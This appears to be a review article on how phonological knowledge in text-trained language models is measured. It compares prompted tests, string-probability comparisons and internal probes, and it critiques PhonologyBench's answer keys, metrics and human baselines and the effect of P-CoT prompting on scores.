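# Prompted and Probed Evaluation of Language Models: What Phonology Tests Reveal and What They Miss

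## Sounds, spelling and three ways to test a text-trained model

Phonology is the sound system of a language, made up of the sounds that distinguish words and the patterns those sounds follow. A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large body of it, and one trained only on writing has no direct contact with sound. Such models can still produce rhymed verse, transcribe words into phonetic symbols and put "an" before "hour", but they make mistakes, often odd ones, when asked directly which words rhyme or how many syllables a sentence has. Researchers disagree about what those mistakes show. The model may have learned little about how words sound, or it may contain the information but fail to use it in its answers. Some researchers therefore examine the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, or the numbers it computes to produce those probabilities.

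### Sounds and how to write them down

A phoneme is a speech sound that distinguishes one word from another. "Cat" and "bat" differ only in their first phoneme, /k/ versus /b/, so linguists call them a minimal pair. In tests of language models, the term covers any two strings that differ only in the feature being tested. Phonemes group into syllables, each built around a peak that is normally a vowel, so "musical" has three syllables.

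English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation. "Cough" and "tough" share their last four letters but do not rhyme, while "night" and "kite" end in different letters but do. Linguists therefore write sounds in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which gives each sound its own symbol. The first pair becomes /kɔf/ and /tʌf/, and the second becomes /naɪt/ and /kaɪt/. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, define a perfect rhyme as two words with the same stressed vowel and the same sounds after it, so only "night" and "kite" qualify. Computational work often uses ARPAbet, a 1970s code that needs only ordinary capital letters. In ARPAbet, "cat" is K AE T and "night" is N AY T. The CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a free list of more than 134,000 English entries with North American pronunciations, uses this code, and Liao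 and Shi take their reference pronunciations from it. Turning a written word into its phonemes is called grapheme-to-phoneme conversion, or G2P.

The list of phonemes is partly a matter of convention. Liao and Shi use 39 for English, whereas McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, use 44. Rhyme in poetry is even less fixed. For *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026) had two experts mark the rhymes in 100 poems in each of seven languages. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with each missed or falsely marked rhyme. Agreement ranged from 0.86 for French to 0.96 for Russian, with English at 0.88. The experts disagreed about rhymes many lines apart and imperfect ones such as "memory" and "amity". When a model's answer for a poem differs from the answer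 key, it may therefore differ only from one reader's judgment.

The form of some words also depends on sound. Linguists call the alternative forms of a word or word part its allomorphs, and "a" and "an" are the allomorphs of the English indefinite article. The choice depends on the first sound of the next word, not its first letter. "University" begins with /j/, the first sound in "yes", so it takes "a". The "h" in "hour" is silent, so the word begins with the vowel /aʊ/ and takes "an". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses such exceptions as test cases because anyone who goes by the first letter gets them wrong.

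### From text to a next-token distribution

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are units from a fixed vocabulary, either whole words or pieces of words, and a separate program called the tokeniser cuts the text into them. Byte-pair encoding, a widespread method described in Sato and Sasano's *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026), starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a body of text. The ordered list of merges then determines how the tokeniser cuts any new text. In their example, the string "abcd" becomes "a" and "bcd" if the merge of "b" with "c" ranks above the merge of "c" with "d", and "ab" and "cd" if the ranking is reversed. The merges depend on frequency and not on pronunciation, so the cuts often fall in the middle of a syllable. Liao and Shi give the example of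 "musical", which a tokeniser may split into "mus" and "ical" although its syllables are "mu", "si" and "cal".

Each token is only a number in the vocabulary list. The model uses that number to look up a row in a table, and the row, a vector of 2,048 numbers in the smallest Llama 3.2 model, is the token's embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. At every layer the model computes a new vector for each token, its hidden state, from the previous layer's vectors for that token and (in the usual design, which reads from left to right) the tokens before it. By the upper layers the hidden state of "night" can therefore reflect the sentence in which it stands. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state h, suitably rescaled, by an output matrix W. This yields one score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

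z = W h,  P(next token = x) = exp(z_x) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

The result is the next-token distribution. Training adjusts the embeddings, the layers and the output matrix until the tokens that come next in the training text receive high probability.

This procedure does not show the model that "night" contains a "t" or shares a vowel with "kite". The model receives the two words as unrelated row numbers. The same word also has several row numbers, because the tokeniser treats it differently with a capital letter or a space in front. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) points out that a model therefore has to learn the same spelling many times.

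Models do learn a good deal about how their tokens are spelled. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained small classifiers to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. With embeddings from GPT-J, an open model, the classifiers reached an F1 of 93.7 out of 100, against 48.4 with random vectors. Grammar explains part of this result. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that has learned which words are adverbs has learned something about their letters. Kaushal and Mahowald argue that tokenisers also contribute by splitting related strings in different ways, which links words to their pieces. Sato and Sasano found that the earlier test was slightly too easy, since long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. When they matched token lengths, accuracy for GPT-J fell from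 88.0% to 84.0%. They also trained a small model on text in which they had replaced every letter at random. It still scored 58.2%, where guessing gives 50%, and they traced the difference to the tokeniser, whose merges leave statistical information about the letters in the order of the pieces. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that models can spell out tokens whose embeddings do not fully contain the letters, which suggests that later layers supply the rest.

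To get from spelling to sound, a model that has recovered the letters n-i-g-h-t must also have learned that "igh" stands for /aɪ/. This route is mostly unavailable in Chinese, because its characters don't correspond systematically to sounds, though some contain partial hints. Ji, Hu and Hu (2026) chose Mandarin partly for that reason in *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*. A Mandarin syllable consists of an optional opening consonant (the initial), the remainder (the final) and a tone, the pitch pattern that distinguishes otherwise identical words.

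### How text can teach pronunciation

Rhymed verse is the most obvious source of information about sound, since poets put words that sound alike in predictable places. RhymeTagger, the program that Plecháč and colleagues tested, looks for words that meet at line ends more often than chance would allow and learns from them which combinations of sounds rhyme. This works because a language has a limited stock of rhymes, so some pairs recur in any large collection of poems. For English, a thousand lines worked as well as a million. Russian needed about 200,000, probably because its many word endings spread the rhymes over more pairs. However, RhymeTagger uses phonetic transcriptions, which a language model lacks. *Deep-speare* (2018) describes a sonnet-writing system that did without them. It compared the last word of a line with the last words of the three other lines in a quatrain, assuming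 that one of the three rhymed, and learned to pick it out from the letters alone. A successor, described in *Learning Rhyming Constraints using Structured Adversaries* (2019), separated rhyming from non-rhyming line endings with an F1 of 0.90 in sonnets and 0.92 in limericks. These results show that verse contains information about sound, but the systems were specialised, and their success does not establish how much a general model extracts from poems it meets as tokens among billions of other sentences.

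Dictionaries give pronunciations explicitly, in phonetic symbols or in respellings such as "DYE-uh-REE-uh" for "diarrhoea". *PhonologyBench* (Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng, 2024), a set of prompted tests of English grapheme-to-phoneme conversion (G2P), syllable counting and rhyming, found that models transcribe common words better than rare ones. The paper suggests that pronunciations of common words are easier to find in the training text and in online dictionaries. A model could memorise such entries one by one without learning any pattern. *Phun-Bench* (Yue and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, first checks that models can convert characters into pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and then separately tests whether they can use the pronunciations they have stored.

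Misspellings also carry information about sound, though less systematically. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) recounts that sociolinguists distinguish respellings that record a way of speaking, such as "workin", from purely written ones, such as "2night". The second sort may also be informative. "2night" reflects no special pronunciation, but it works only because "two" and "to" sound the same, and a model trained on "2night" and "tonight" in the same contexts gets a hint of that. It is doubtful how much a model can learn from such hints. Ji and colleagues cite earlier studies of Chinese in which models handled familiar internet puns on homophones (words that sound the same), but their performance fell sharply on rare or controlled items, which suggests that they had memorised the puns.

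The articles "a" and "an" are also a very reliable source of information about sounds. Every "an hour" in the training text marks "hour" as a word that begins with a vowel sound, and Kim and Lee could sort thousands of tokens by their first sound by counting how often each followed "a" or "an" in Wikipedia. This evidence covers only the first sound of a word. It also differs in kind from a dictionary entry because, as Kim and Lee observe, a model can learn which article to use from the words that follow each one, but it learns to make statements about sounds from texts that describe pronunciation. Human speakers rely on hearing the word for both abilities, but a model that uses "an" correctly may still answer questions about vowels incorrectly.

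### One rhyme, three readings

The simplest way to test whether a model has learned that "night" rhymes with "kite" is to ask it a yes-or-no question and score the reply. This is a prompted test. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call the ability it draws on metalinguistic judgment, because the model must make a statement about language. Some people call such tests "generative" because the model produces an answer. This use of the word is unrelated to generative phonology, the school of linguistics that derives pronunciations by rule from underlying forms.

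To judge correctly whether two words rhyme, a model needs information about their vowels, but it also has to connect the word "rhyme" with that information and give its verdict in the form requested. Plecháč and colleagues gave three models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) whole poems and one worked example, and asked for the rhyming words as a structured list. On English the models scored between 0.57 and 0.67, against 0.86 for RhymeTagger. They missed the rhyme between "praise" and "days" and grouped "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone", which share only a final letter. Plecháč and colleagues conclude that the models lack any phonetic representation. These errors do look like reliance on spelling, but some failures have other likely causes. One model treated a ballad as a series of couplets and so paired "head" with "stallion", and an earlier version of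 the task, which asked for line numbers, failed altogether. Since the task itself causes some of the failures, and since such models write rhymed poetry perfectly well, as Plecháč and colleagues themselves remark, it is hard to infer from the bad answers that the models lack phonetic information.

The evaluator can also leave out the question and compare two strings, say "Night rhymes with kite" and "Night rhymes with kit". The probability of a string follows from the next-token distributions, since one need only add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token in turn:

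log P(w₁ … wₙ) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the true sentence than to the false one. Ji and colleagues tested a family of Chinese models this way, using sentences stating that two characters have the same initial, final and tone. For instance, one sentence pairs 摆 (bǎi) with its homophone 百 (bǎi), and the other pairs it with 白 (bái), which differs in tone. The method's weakness is that a string can be probable for reasons unrelated to sound. Accuracy fell as the wrong pair of characters became more common relative to the right one. When the two pairs were equally common, the models still scored from 57.5% for the smallest to 77.5% for the largest, where chance is 50%. The test sentences are also explicit statements about pronunciation. A test closer to ordinary writing would take a couplet whose first line ends in "night" and compare the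 probability of "kite" with that of an equally suitable word that does not rhyme.

The third course is to disregard the output and look inside. The evaluator feeds the model the two words, copies the hidden state h of the last token at some layer, and does the same for many other pairs. A simple classifier, known as a probe, then learns weights w and a constant b such that

P(rhyme) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

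is high for rhyming pairs and low for the rest. Liao and Shi used 200 pairs of each kind. They admitted only rhymes whose last three letters differ, as those of "night" and "kite" do, so that the probe could not succeed by matching endings. If it classifies pairs that it did not meet in training, the hidden states must contain something that separates rhymes from non-rhymes. McLaughlin and colleagues asked for less and trained a probe to list the phonemes of a single word from its embedding; that "night" and "kite" share /aɪ/ and /t/ would then follow without any notion of rhyme. In both cases it is the researcher who extracts the property, and the model may make no use of it when it writes.

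### The objection to prompted tests

A model can answer a prompted question about a rhyme incorrectly, yet assign a higher probability to the true sentence than to the false one and have internal states from which a probe can recover the rhyme. The dispute over phonology tests starts from this possibility. Goriely and Buttery (2025), in *BabyLM's First Words*, object that PhonologyBench relies on prompts and so tests phonology through metalinguistic judgment, a method that Hu and Levy had argued is inferior to quantities taken directly from the model. They make the objection briefly, in a review of earlier work, and support it with no experiment. Hu and Levy had studied word prediction, plausibility and grammar, but not sound, so whether their finding carries over to phonology needs to be tested. Goriely and Buttery also go further than most critics of prompting. They hold that the usual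 word-piece tokens are unsuitable for studying phonological units, and they train their own small models on sequences of phonemes. Suvarna and colleagues designed PhonologyBench to help people choose a model for writing poems or teaching a language, and someone who needs a rhyme will ordinarily ask the model for it.

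## What prompted phonology tests ask and how they are scored

PhonologyBench, which Goriely and Buttery object to, consists of about 4,000 short requests, such as to transcribe a word, count the syllables in a sentence, or name five words that rhyme with a given word. In 2024, Suvarna and colleagues gave these requests to six chat models without any worked examples (zero-shot prompting) and compared the replies with an answer key. They found the results surprisingly good for programs trained only on writing, though well short of human performance. They concluded that the models rely on "side evidence" from places in their training text where people use phonological concepts. How well the scores support that conclusion depends on what a model needs besides phonology to answer correctly, and on the quality of the answer key.

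### Three tasks and three answer keys

The transcription task (G2P) covers some 3,000 English words from the 2021 SIGMORPHON shared task, a competition to build programs that predict pronunciations. About a third of the words are common and the rest are rarer, judging by how many documents in a large web collection contain them. In the prompt, Suvarna and colleagues address the model as an expert in American English phonology, ask it to transcribe the word's pronunciation, and allow the answer "NONE" if it cannot. They score the answers against the competition's IPA transcriptions, called "gold references".

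For syllable counting, Suvarna and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from romance novels and from short stories on Reddit. They gave the model a definition of a syllable and asked it for the total in each sentence. They produced the answer key automatically with an open-source G2P program, which looks words up in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary and uses a small neural network for words it cannot find. A reply earns a point only if its total matches the key exactly.

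The rhyming task has 200 common and 100 rare words, and the model must name five rhymes for each. Here the key is WordHippo, an online rhyming dictionary, which supplied about 1,200 acceptable answers per word, including imperfect ("slant") rhymes. Unlike the syllable task, this one gives partial credit. If rᵢ of the five answers for word i are in the dictionary's list, the success rate over N words is

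SR = (1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ / 5)

Scores depend heavily on the metric. GPT-4 named acceptable rhymes for common words 69.1% of the time. If it had to get all five rhymes right to earn a point, and its errors were independent, it would score about 16% (0.691⁵). Comparing percentages from the rhyming and syllable tasks therefore cannot show that rhyming is the easier skill.

### The scores

The six models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures describe systems several generations behind current ones. All are percentages.

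| | G2P, common / rare words | Syllables | Rhymes, common / rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 18.0 / 12.6 | 6.9 | 32.4 / 15.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.3 / 2.4 | 6.8 | 25.1 / 8.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 22.0 / 18.1 | 6.6 | 38.4 / 17.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.6 / 34.4 | 19.6 | 66.5 / 42.7 |
| GPT-4 | 51.9 / 38.1 | 23.3 | 69.1 / 46.1 |
| Claude-3-Sonnet | 52.7 / 40.2 | 55.3 | 62.4 / 39.6 |
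| Simple program | 62.4 / 52.8 | 12.1 | – |
| Human | – | 90.0 | 86.4 / 60.4 |

The simple program for G2P is the same dictionary-based software that produced the syllable key. The one for syllables is a script that counts the letters a, e, i, o and u.

Suvarna and colleagues report a 45% gap between models and people for syllable counting in their abstract, but in their table Claude-3-Sonnet's 55.3% is 34.7 points below the human 90.0%. Claude's score is about 45 points below 100%, so they may have subtracted it from a perfect score by mistake. Their 17% gap for rhyming matches the table for common words, where people scored 86.4% and GPT-4 scored 69.1%. On rare words the difference is about 14 points.

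The paper also defines G2P accuracy inconsistently. The body defines it as the percentage of words whose whole phoneme sequence is identical to the reference, while the captions to the result tables define it as the percentage of correct phonemes. Mistral transcribed "oath" as /oːθ/ where the key has /oʊθ/, which scores zero by the first definition and half a point by the second. The reported numbers are almost certainly based on whole words. If GPT-4 had got only 51.9% of individual phonemes right in common English words, its transcriptions would be close to unreadable, and a program that consults a pronouncing dictionary should get more than 62.4% of phonemes right. Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025) also scored whole words when they reran the benchmark on later models in *P-CoT*, and they described this as the original method.

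Whole-word scoring matters for another of the paper's findings, that all six models did better on common words that OpenAI's tokeniser keeps in one piece than on those it splits. GPT-4 scored 58.0% on unsplit words and 49.2% on split ones, and Claude-3-Sonnet scored 64.8% and 47.3%. (The paper's overview of the data lists 700 unsplit and 200 split words, but its text says 30% are unsplit. The text is right, since every model's overall score on common words matches a weight of about 30% on unsplit words.) Suvarna and colleagues suggest that splitting a word destroys information about its phonological structure. It may, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. Claude, LLaMA and Mistral have their own tokenisers, which may split words differently from OpenAI's, yet Claude shows the widest gap. Tokenisers also tend to keep short words whole, and short words have fewer phonemes to get wrong.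 A model that gets each phoneme right with probability 0.9 will transcribe 66% of four-phoneme words perfectly and 48% of seven-phoneme words, regardless of how they are tokenised.

### From knowing a pronunciation to earning a point

To answer any of these questions correctly, a model has to understand the instruction, retrieve the pronunciation of each word involved, and perform some operation on it, such as counting the vowels or comparing the ending with that of another word. It must then write a result that is in the required form and matches the answer key. Retrieval and part of the operation require knowledge of sounds, but an error at any other step lowers the score just as much.

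Transcription takes the fewest steps, since the model only has to retrieve the pronunciation and write it down. The main risk is that its notation won't match the answer key. The prompt that Suvarna and colleagues print in their appendix does not mention IPA, although the sample exchanges elsewhere in the paper do. A model that replied to the printed version with B R AE S for "brass" would have given a correct transcription in ARPAbet and received no credit. Even in IPA, the same pronunciation can be written with or without stress marks, with /r/ or /ɹ/, and with /ei/ or /eɪ/. A model cannot determine which conventions the key uses unless the prompt shows them. When Jang and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on common words rose from 51.6% to 79.3%. The examples may well have taught the model how to write the pronunciations, since three examples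 could hardly have taught it how hundreds of other words are pronounced.

To produce a rhyme, the model must retrieve the sound of the given word, find other words with the same ending, and match the right part of the word. Asked for rhymes for "trademarks", Claude-3-Sonnet offered an invented word, "spacebarks", followed by "masquerades", "charades", "crusades" and "blockades". The four real words rhyme perfectly with one another and with "trades". Claude seems to have matched the first half of the compound instead of the second, which is a mistake more about which part of the word to rhyme than about how the words sound. "Spacebarks" ends in the right sounds, but a dictionary of real words will not list it. Asked for rhymes for "submitted", LLaMA-2 twice gave "submitted" itself. The prompt does not forbid repeating the word, but a person would assume that repeating it is not allowed.

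Syllable counting has the longest chain, and the paper's sample answers show where one model went wrong. The sentence was "She meets him randomly in the woods at his family's cabin", which has 16 syllables according to the key. LLaMA-2 listed a count for each word and got four wrong. It gave "meets" and "woods" two syllables each instead of one, "family's" two instead of three, and "cabin" one instead of two. These errors cancel, so the list adds up to 16, and the model would have earned the point if it had added correctly. Instead it reported 11, the number of words in the sentence. On a second example it listed nine words and reported nine syllables, where the key has ten. In both cases it appears to have counted the lines of its own list.

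The same sentence gives reason to doubt the vowel-counting script as a baseline. Counting the letters a, e, i, o and u also gives 16, because the double letters in "meets" and "woods" make up for the syllables that the script misses in "randomly" and "family's". Suvarna and colleagues infer from LLaMA-2 and Mistral scoring below the script that these models have no innate understanding of syllables and their relation to vowels. But the script has no instruction to interpret and makes no arithmetic errors. A model with better phonology than the script's crude rule could easily score lower because its arithmetic is poor.

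### Twelve words at 95 per cent

Long chains lower a score even when every link is strong. Suppose that a model counts the syllables of any single word correctly with probability 0.95, and that the words are independent. For a sentence of twelve words, the probability that it gets all of them right is

P(all 12 correct) = 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

Applying the formula in reverse converts sentence scores into word accuracy. If every sentence had twelve words, Claude-3-Sonnet's 55.3% would correspond to about 95%, GPT-4's 23.3% to 89%, and the human 90.0% to about 99%. The gap between Claude and the human would shrink from 35 points to about four. Because the sentences vary in length, these figures don't estimate what the models can do, but they show how much small word-level errors can lower a sentence score.

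The calculation assumes that all words are equally hard, although "the" is easier than "family's". It also assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in a few difficult sentences, more than 54% of sentences will have no errors, and in the extreme case where one sentence in twenty contains all the errors, 95% will have none. The calculation also ignores mistakes in the addition. A model that adds correctly nine times out of ten would drop from 54% to 49%.

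The 54% estimate counts a sentence as correct only if every word in it is correct, but the benchmark checks only the total, and errors can cancel, as LLaMA-2's did. If every wrong count is off by one and is equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of a correct total rises to about 59%. Nearly all of the increase comes from sentences with exactly two errors, which cancel half the time. If a model errs in only one direction, for instance by always dropping weak syllables, its errors can't cancel and the chance stays at 54%.

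In Suvarna and colleagues' results, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 24.2% on sentences with one clause to 15.3% on sentences with more, and GPT-3.5's fell from 20.2% to 14.0%. Separately, the models did better on sentences of length 6 than of length 13. Suvarna and colleagues take the decline on complex sentences as a sign that models rely on statistical associations and lack phonological reasoning, but they also note that complex sentences tend to be longer. Length alone can lower accuracy. A model that counted the syllables in each word correctly 95% of the time would get 74% of six-word sentences right, but only 51% of thirteen-word sentences. Claude-3-Sonnet fits neither explanation, since it did better on complex sentences (65.0%) than on simple ones (53.4%). Suvarna and colleagues tentatively attribute this to its training data and its skill with long inputs.

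Liao and Shi also suspect that prompted tests such as PhonologyBench underestimate phonological knowledge. The sample answers and the arithmetic make that plausible for syllables in particular. They don't establish how large the underestimate is, because when a model answers 12 and the answer key has 16, we can't tell whether it miscounted the syllables in individual words or added them up wrong.

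### How reliable the keys are

The transcriptions in the G2P key come from Wiktionary, a dictionary that anyone can edit. Gautam, Li and colleagues (2021) examined them closely for their entry in the SIGMORPHON competition, described in *Avengers, Ensemble! Benefits of ensembling in grapheme-to-phoneme prediction*. English has about 45 phonemes at most, but the competition's training data contained 124 different symbols. Some contributors marked fine phonetic detail and others did not, so "kill" begins with /kʰ/ (a k with a puff of breath) and "killer" with plain /k/. In more than 200 cases, contributors typed /r/, which stands for a trilled r in IPA, instead of the English /ɹ/.

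Accents also cause problems. Many Americans pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, and many do not. In the data, "cot" (/kɑt/) and "caught" (/kɔt/) have different vowels, as they do for speakers who distinguish the two, but "aughts" has the vowel of "cot", as it does for speakers who merge them. A speaker with a consistent accent therefore couldn't match the data on both "caught" and "aughts".

The competition's test items also had such faults. The key for "unilateral" has /r/, so all seven programs that Gautam and colleagues had combined into their best entry were marked wrong for answering with the correct /ɹ/. The programs were also marked wrong on "warble", because they wrote a short vowel before the final l, which is a syllable by itself in the key. Gautam and colleagues call this difference functionally non-distinct. They had considered correcting this inconsistency in their training data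 but decided against it, since the test data would contain it too and consistent answers would probably have lost them points.

The best entry, trained on more than 33,000 examples of these transcriptions, still disagreed with the key on 37% of the test words. For 23% of the words, none of the seven programs produced the expected answer. Some of these failures were real errors, such as reading the "ch" in "backache" as the sound in "church" or making "acres" rhyme with "degrees", but Gautam and colleagues name noise in the data as a major source. PhonologyBench draws its words from the same competition, and its dictionary-based program reached only 62.4% on common words, about the same accuracy as the best entry. A language model that has seen no examples of the key's conventions is unlikely to get near 100% even with perfect knowledge of American pronunciation, so GPT-4's 51.9% should be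 compared with an achievable maximum that is well below 100% and that nobody has measured.

The syllable key has fewer notation problems, since the choice between /r/ and /ɹ/ doesn't change the number of vowels. But it has to use one pronunciation for words that speakers pronounce in several ways. Many people say "family" with two syllables, and LLaMA-2's count for "family's" was wrong only under the three-syllable pronunciation. One such word can change the total for a sentence.

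The answer key for rhymes includes some imperfect ones, such as "uplifted" for "submitted" and "monarchs" for "trademarks". Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge that the list, though large, may still lack some valid answers. A score on this task therefore measures agreement with WordHippo.

### Correct answers that need no phonology

Prompted tests can also overstate what a model has learned. Wiktionary is on the open web, so a model trained on web text may have seen the entry used as the reference. It could then reproduce the transcription of "oath" from memory without having learned that "th" usually stands for /θ/. Errors in the key make this worse. A model that had memorised Wiktionary's transcription of "unilateral", including its faulty symbol, would score higher than one that worked out the pronunciation and transcribed it correctly.

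Recall would also explain why the three strongest models scored 12 to 14 points higher on common words than on rare ones. They still got around 40% of the rarer words right, which could reflect some knowledge of spelling rules, but dictionaries list those words too, so the models may have recalled them. Separating the two explanations would require invented words, and PhonologyBench has none.

Rhyme tests allow a different short cut, because the model produces its own answers and can give the rhymes that are easiest to find. GPT-4's five rhymes for "submitted" were "admitted", "committed", "permitted", "omitted" and "transmitted", which all share its last six letters. These are correct rhymes, but a program using only spelling could have found them all. Unlike Liao and Shi, Suvarna and colleagues did not exclude rhymes with matching spellings, and they do not report how many of the correct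 answers had a different spelling at the end.

After fine-tuning (further training) on the common words of the rhyming task, LLaMA-2 scored 15.8% on the rare words, against 15.6% before. The paper infers that more training on spelling does not improve rhyming. But the training used 200 words, two passes through the data and a very low learning rate, so it may have been too slight to change anything.

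Syllable counting is the task least open to copying from training data. That data may include a dictionary entry that marks the syllables of "randomly", but it is unlikely to include the total for a particular sentence from a romance novel. However, syllable counting also has the most ways for a model to fail even when it has the relevant knowledge.

### The people in the comparison

The human baseline for counting syllables comes from one annotator with a graduate-level education in engineering and a working proficiency in English. Suvarna and colleagues do not state how many sentences the annotator counted, but the sample was probably small. The annotator scored 93.3% on sentences with one clause and 86.7% on the others, and the overall score of 90.0% is the plain average of the two. If the annotator had counted all 1,000 sentences, about three quarters of which have one clause, the overall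 score would have been close to 91.6%. Scores of 14 out of 15 and 13 out of 15 would produce exactly the published percentages. If the sample was 30 sentences, the 95% confidence interval around 90% runs from roughly 74% to 97%. Claude-3-Sonnet would still fall clearly below that range, but the size of the gap would be quite uncertain.

Two native speakers of American English provided the rhyming baseline. Suvarna and colleagues paid $18 an hour and spent $100 on annotation, which buys about five and a half hours. If both people worked through all 300 words, they had at most about half a minute per word to think of five rhymes. That may help to explain why they fell almost 14 points short of a perfect score on common words, though gaps in the rhyming dictionary could have contributed. On rare words they scored only 60.4%. Some of these words come from a study list for spelling competitions,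 and a person who has never heard a word may not know how to say it. A model could therefore exceed the human score by having a larger vocabulary, without being any better at rhyming.

G2P has no human baseline. An untrained speaker who knows how to say "oath" would probably score near zero, because few people can write IPA. That score would not mean the speaker doesn't know the sounds of English.

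### Other forms of question

Some prompted tests avoid the trouble with notation by offering a choice of answers. LMentry, a 2022 collection of elementary English tasks, includes questions about which of two words rhymes with a third and which of two sounds the same as it. KoBALT, a Korean benchmark from 2025, also has multiple-choice questions on phonology. In *Phun-Bench*, Yue and colleagues argue that existing tests of phonology in language models either can be passed by rote memorisation or mix phonology with other abilities. PhonologyBench has examples of both, with transcription closer to the first fault and syllable counting to the second. Multiple choice removes much of the difficulty of writing an answer, but it makes a correct guess more likely. Claude-3-Sonnet led syllable counting by a wide margin with 55%, but that score would be barely above the 50% expected from guessing on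 questions with two options.

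## How the prompt and visible reasoning change the score

Suvarna and colleagues gave each model a bare instruction with no worked examples. If the low scores came partly from trouble with the task, a better prompt should raise them without any new training. Researchers have tried adding solved examples and explanations to the prompt, and letting the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Either can raise a score by tens of points, though the effect varies a lot between models. Written reasoning also changes the task, because a model that first writes out how each word sounds can then use that text to answer.

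### A lesson inside the prompt

Jang and colleagues reran PhonologyBench on twelve models from 2023 and 2024, eight of them open and four from OpenAI and Anthropic. They tested each model with no examples, then with three or five solved examples before the question (few-shot prompting), and finally with the same examples rewritten as a conversation between a teacher and a student. They call this last method Pedagogically-motivated Participatory Chain-of-Thought, or P-CoT. It is based on the idea from education research that pupils learn best by working out a principle from problems as the teacher gradually withdraws help.

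The syllable prompt casts the model as an expert in American English phonology who is teaching a student, and defines a syllable as a unit with exactly one vowel sound. In one example, the student presents a sentence and the teacher suggests looking for the vowel sounds in each word. The student lists the words with their syllable counts ("Grace" 1, "resigned" 2, "upbringing" 3), adds them up when told to, and answers 22, which the teacher confirms. After one, three or five such examples, the prompt gives the test sentence without any hints about its words and asks for only the total. Jang and colleagues wrote the whole conversation in advance, except for the last answer, which the model supplies.

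In the transcription task, the model plays the student, and the examples show how to write words such as "apparently" in IPA, with comments on stress and the American r. Jang and colleagues tried both roles for each task and reported the higher score, which slightly favours their method.

The table shows seven of the twelve models. Each cell gives the percentage correct with no examples, with three plain examples, and with the same three examples as a P-CoT dialogue.

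| | Rhymes, common words | G2P, common words | Syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 26.8 / 28.5 / 71.6 | 15.0 / 19.2 / 21.9 | 2.9 / 3.7 / 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 / 21.2 / 45.8 | 18.6 / 19.9 / 17.9 | 1.0 / 2.1 / 10.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.3 / 65.3 / 76.5 | 40.5 / 42.9 / 48.8 | 18.6 / 13.5 / 28.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.7 / 72.9 / 80.5 | 43.2 / 60.3 / 68.3 | 16.0 / 19.1 / 46.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 / 73.8 / 86.0 | 49.8 / 69.5 / 69.8 | 20.8 / 20.9 / 22.2 |
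| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4 / 76.9 / 83.1 | 51.6 / 79.3 / 81.3 | 20.2 / 24.8 / 28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.5 / 70.2 / 81.7 | 49.3 / 76.4 / 75.1 | 21.1 / 20.7 / 57.4 |

Plain examples made little difference on rhyming, but the dialogue helped all twelve models. With five examples, Mistral-7B reached 78.8%, a gain of 52 points, the largest in the study. GPT-4o came within half a point of the human score on common words. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, passed the human score on rare words (62.3% against 60.4%).

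In transcription, by contrast, plain examples produced most of the gain for the strongest models, and the dialogue added little. On rare words, the difference between P-CoT and plain examples was not statistically significant.

The effect on syllable scores varied by model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score nearly tripled, GPT-4o's hardly changed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as well with five plain examples (32.9%) as with any version of the dialogue. Mistral-7B's figure is less certain because the paper reports identical syllable scores for it and Ministral-8B on both of the longer dialogues, which may be a copying error.

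Jang and colleagues' tables contain exceptions to their claim that P-CoT improved every model on every task. Qwen2.5-7B transcribed common words slightly worse with the P-CoT dialogue than with no examples, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's score for rare rhymes fell from 41.5% to 34.8% with the shortest version of the prompt.

### What a higher score shows

Prompting doesn't change the model. Mistral-7B's score rose from 26.8% to 78.8% with a prompt that included five examples. Five examples aren't enough to teach a model which words rhyme with two hundred others, so it must already have had most of the information behind the higher score, and 26.8% was a poor measure of what it had learned. Similarly, GPT-4o's flat syllable scores don't show that it lacks the information, since a different prompt might have helped.

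It is less clear that the information concerns sound. The examples pair "information" with "isolation" and "operation", and "transport" with "passport" and "report", so they may only have encouraged models to match the last few letters. PhonologyBench does not prevent this short cut, and Jang and colleagues did not separate rhymes with matching spellings from other rhymes.

The examples may also show the model which answers count as correct. The longest rhyme prompt lists "unity" and "activity" as rhymes for "technology", and "beginning" for "interesting". None of these is a perfect rhyme, but they indicate that a shared final syllable is enough. This is unlikely to be the main cause of the gains on rhyming, because the plain prompts contained the same examples and helped much less. It more plausibly explains the gains on transcription, where plain examples helped most.

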